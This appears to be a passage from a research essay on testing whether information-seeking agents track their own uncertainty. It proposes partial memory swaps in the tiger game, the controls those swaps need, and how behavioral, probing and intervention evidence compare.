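A decisive experiment on an information-seeking agent would change how certain the agent is while leaving its best guess alone, and then test several kinds of decision. The single tiger game is well suited to this. Suppose two copies of a trained agent have each heard five sounds, each correct 85% of the time:

- The uncertain copy has heard right, left, right, left, right. The lead is one, and the left door is safe with probability 0.85.
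- The certain copy has heard left, right, right, right, right. The lead is three, and the left door is safe with probability 0.9945.

Both copies have the same best guess, have listened for the same length of time and have just heard the same sound. The uncertain copy should listen again, and the certain copy should open the left door.

Moving the certain copy's entire memory into the uncertain copy would show little. If memory is the agent's only link to the past, the uncertain copy would behave as if it had heard the other five sounds, and the researchers could have achieved that by playing them. They learn more by moving only the part of the memory that seems to hold the certainty. Let **w** be a direction of length 1 along which a probe can detect certainty, **m** the uncertain copy's memory and **n** the certain copy's. The new memory is

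**m′** = **m** + (**w**·**n** − **w**·**m**)**w**

This gives the uncertain copy the certain copy's value along **w** and leaves the rest of its memory as it was.

The result might still be misleading if **w** represents only an urge to open a door. Kumaran and colleagues face the same objection. The table shows how to tell whether **w** represents more than this urge.

| Test | No swap | The swap moves certainty | The swap moves only an urge to open |
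| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent must open a door now | Left | Left | Left |
| The agent may listen or open a door | Listens | Opens left | Opens left |
| The agent hears two sounds from the left, then must open a door | Right | Left | Right |
| The agent may exchange its bet on the left door for a lottery that wins 95% of the time | Exchanges it | Keeps it | Exchanges it |

If the swap moves certainty, the agent should listen less, keep the same best guess and need more contrary evidence to change it. The opposite swap should make the certain copy listen again. Both results would also fit an agent that only keeps a count. The researchers could test how widely the agent can use that count by announcing, after the swap, a new accuracy for the sounds, as in the earlier transfer tests.

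There seems to be no published example of this experiment with an agent that decides when to look. The closest work is on prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports changing the part of a language model's memory that represents its belief state and testing whether its predictions changed to match. Any belief about a hidden state also implies a prediction about the next word or symbol, so the change might have worked through that prediction alone. The researchers therefore also changed beliefs in a way that left the next prediction the same, and found a distinctive effect on the model's internal activity. This resembles changing certainty while keeping the best guess fixed, but the model could not choose whether to gather evidence.

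*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) also edits beliefs in a transformer's memory. The researchers specify the process that generates the data, so they can calculate the correct beliefs exactly. They compare the edit with several baselines, including an unrelated one. An experiment with the tiger would need similar controls.

### Unnatural states and backup pathways

A partial swap can create a memory that no history would produce. After five sounds, the lead can be one, three or five, but never two. If researchers moved a lead of two into a memory that also records five sounds, the agent's reaction might not show how it normally works. Using histories of equal length avoids this problem. The researchers should also swap memories between two histories that leave the same lead, such as left-right-right-right-right and right-left-right-right-right. This swap should not affect behavior, so any change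 would be a sign that the swap damaged the memory.

An agent that always opens a door at a lead of three never hears another sound after reaching that lead in training, so it may react badly to the contrary sounds in the test just because they are unfamiliar. The researchers could give it this experience by keeping the doors locked for a random number of sounds during training.

A swap can also have no effect even when the agent uses its certainty. The network may store its certainty in two places, so the unchanged copy still guides its choices. A language model usually still has the evidence in its prompt and may recalculate the odds from it. A failed swap is convincing only if the researchers have changed every copy of the certainty they can find and shown that the same method can change something else, such as the best guess.

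### Weighing actions, decoding and intervention

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | The agent's choices depend on something that varies with its uncertainty | A cue or habit may produce the same choices, and poor planning may hide the agent's uncertainty |
| Decoding | The agent's memory contains information about its uncertainty | The agent may not use the information, and the probe may detect only how hard the task looks |
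| Intervention | Changing part of the memory changes the agent's choices | The change may affect the action directly or create an unnatural state, and a backup may cancel its effect |

When a probe detects uncertainty but the agent's actions don't reflect it, researchers should first check whether the agent had a reason to act differently. In When2Tool, most of the extra tool calls carried no penalty, so the agent had little reason to avoid them. If the agent still ignores the information when using it would help, the best conclusion is that it stores the information but doesn't use it for that decision, though it might for another.

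An agent's actions can also fail to show what it is trying to do. When Sun and colleagues asked the two Llama models to reason before acting, the models' tool calls fell almost to zero. The models often wrote that they intended to call a tool but did not produce a valid call. Someone who counted only the calls would have concluded that the models had stopped seeking information.

When actions vary with uncertainty but a probe finds nothing, the actions are usually better evidence, if the experimenter has ruled out visible cues. The probe may be too simple. Suppose an agent stores the lead as a positive number when the left door looks safer and a negative one when the right door does. If leads of 3, 1, −1 and −3 are equally common, a linear probe can't predict certainty from this number at all, because the agent is as certain at 3 as at −3. A probe that could square the number would predict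 certainty perfectly.

If an intervention changes how often an agent looks, but its looking doesn't normally vary with its uncertainty, the researchers have found a way to control the action, but not evidence that the agent tracks its uncertainty. If the agent's actions and a probe both point to uncertainty but an intervention has no effect, a plausible explanation is that the agent has a backup pathway or that the researchers intervened in the wrong place. This explanation becomes less plausible as they change more of the memory without any effect.

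Kumaran and colleagues' study is the strongest of these because it combines all three kinds of evidence on one decision. But it has all three only for Gemma, and the model was mainly deciding whether to abstain, with no new information to use afterward. Researchers could not steer GPT-4o because they had no access to its internals. Outsiders studying such models have to rely on actions, so experiments need to separately vary the evidence, the stakes and what the agent must give up to look.
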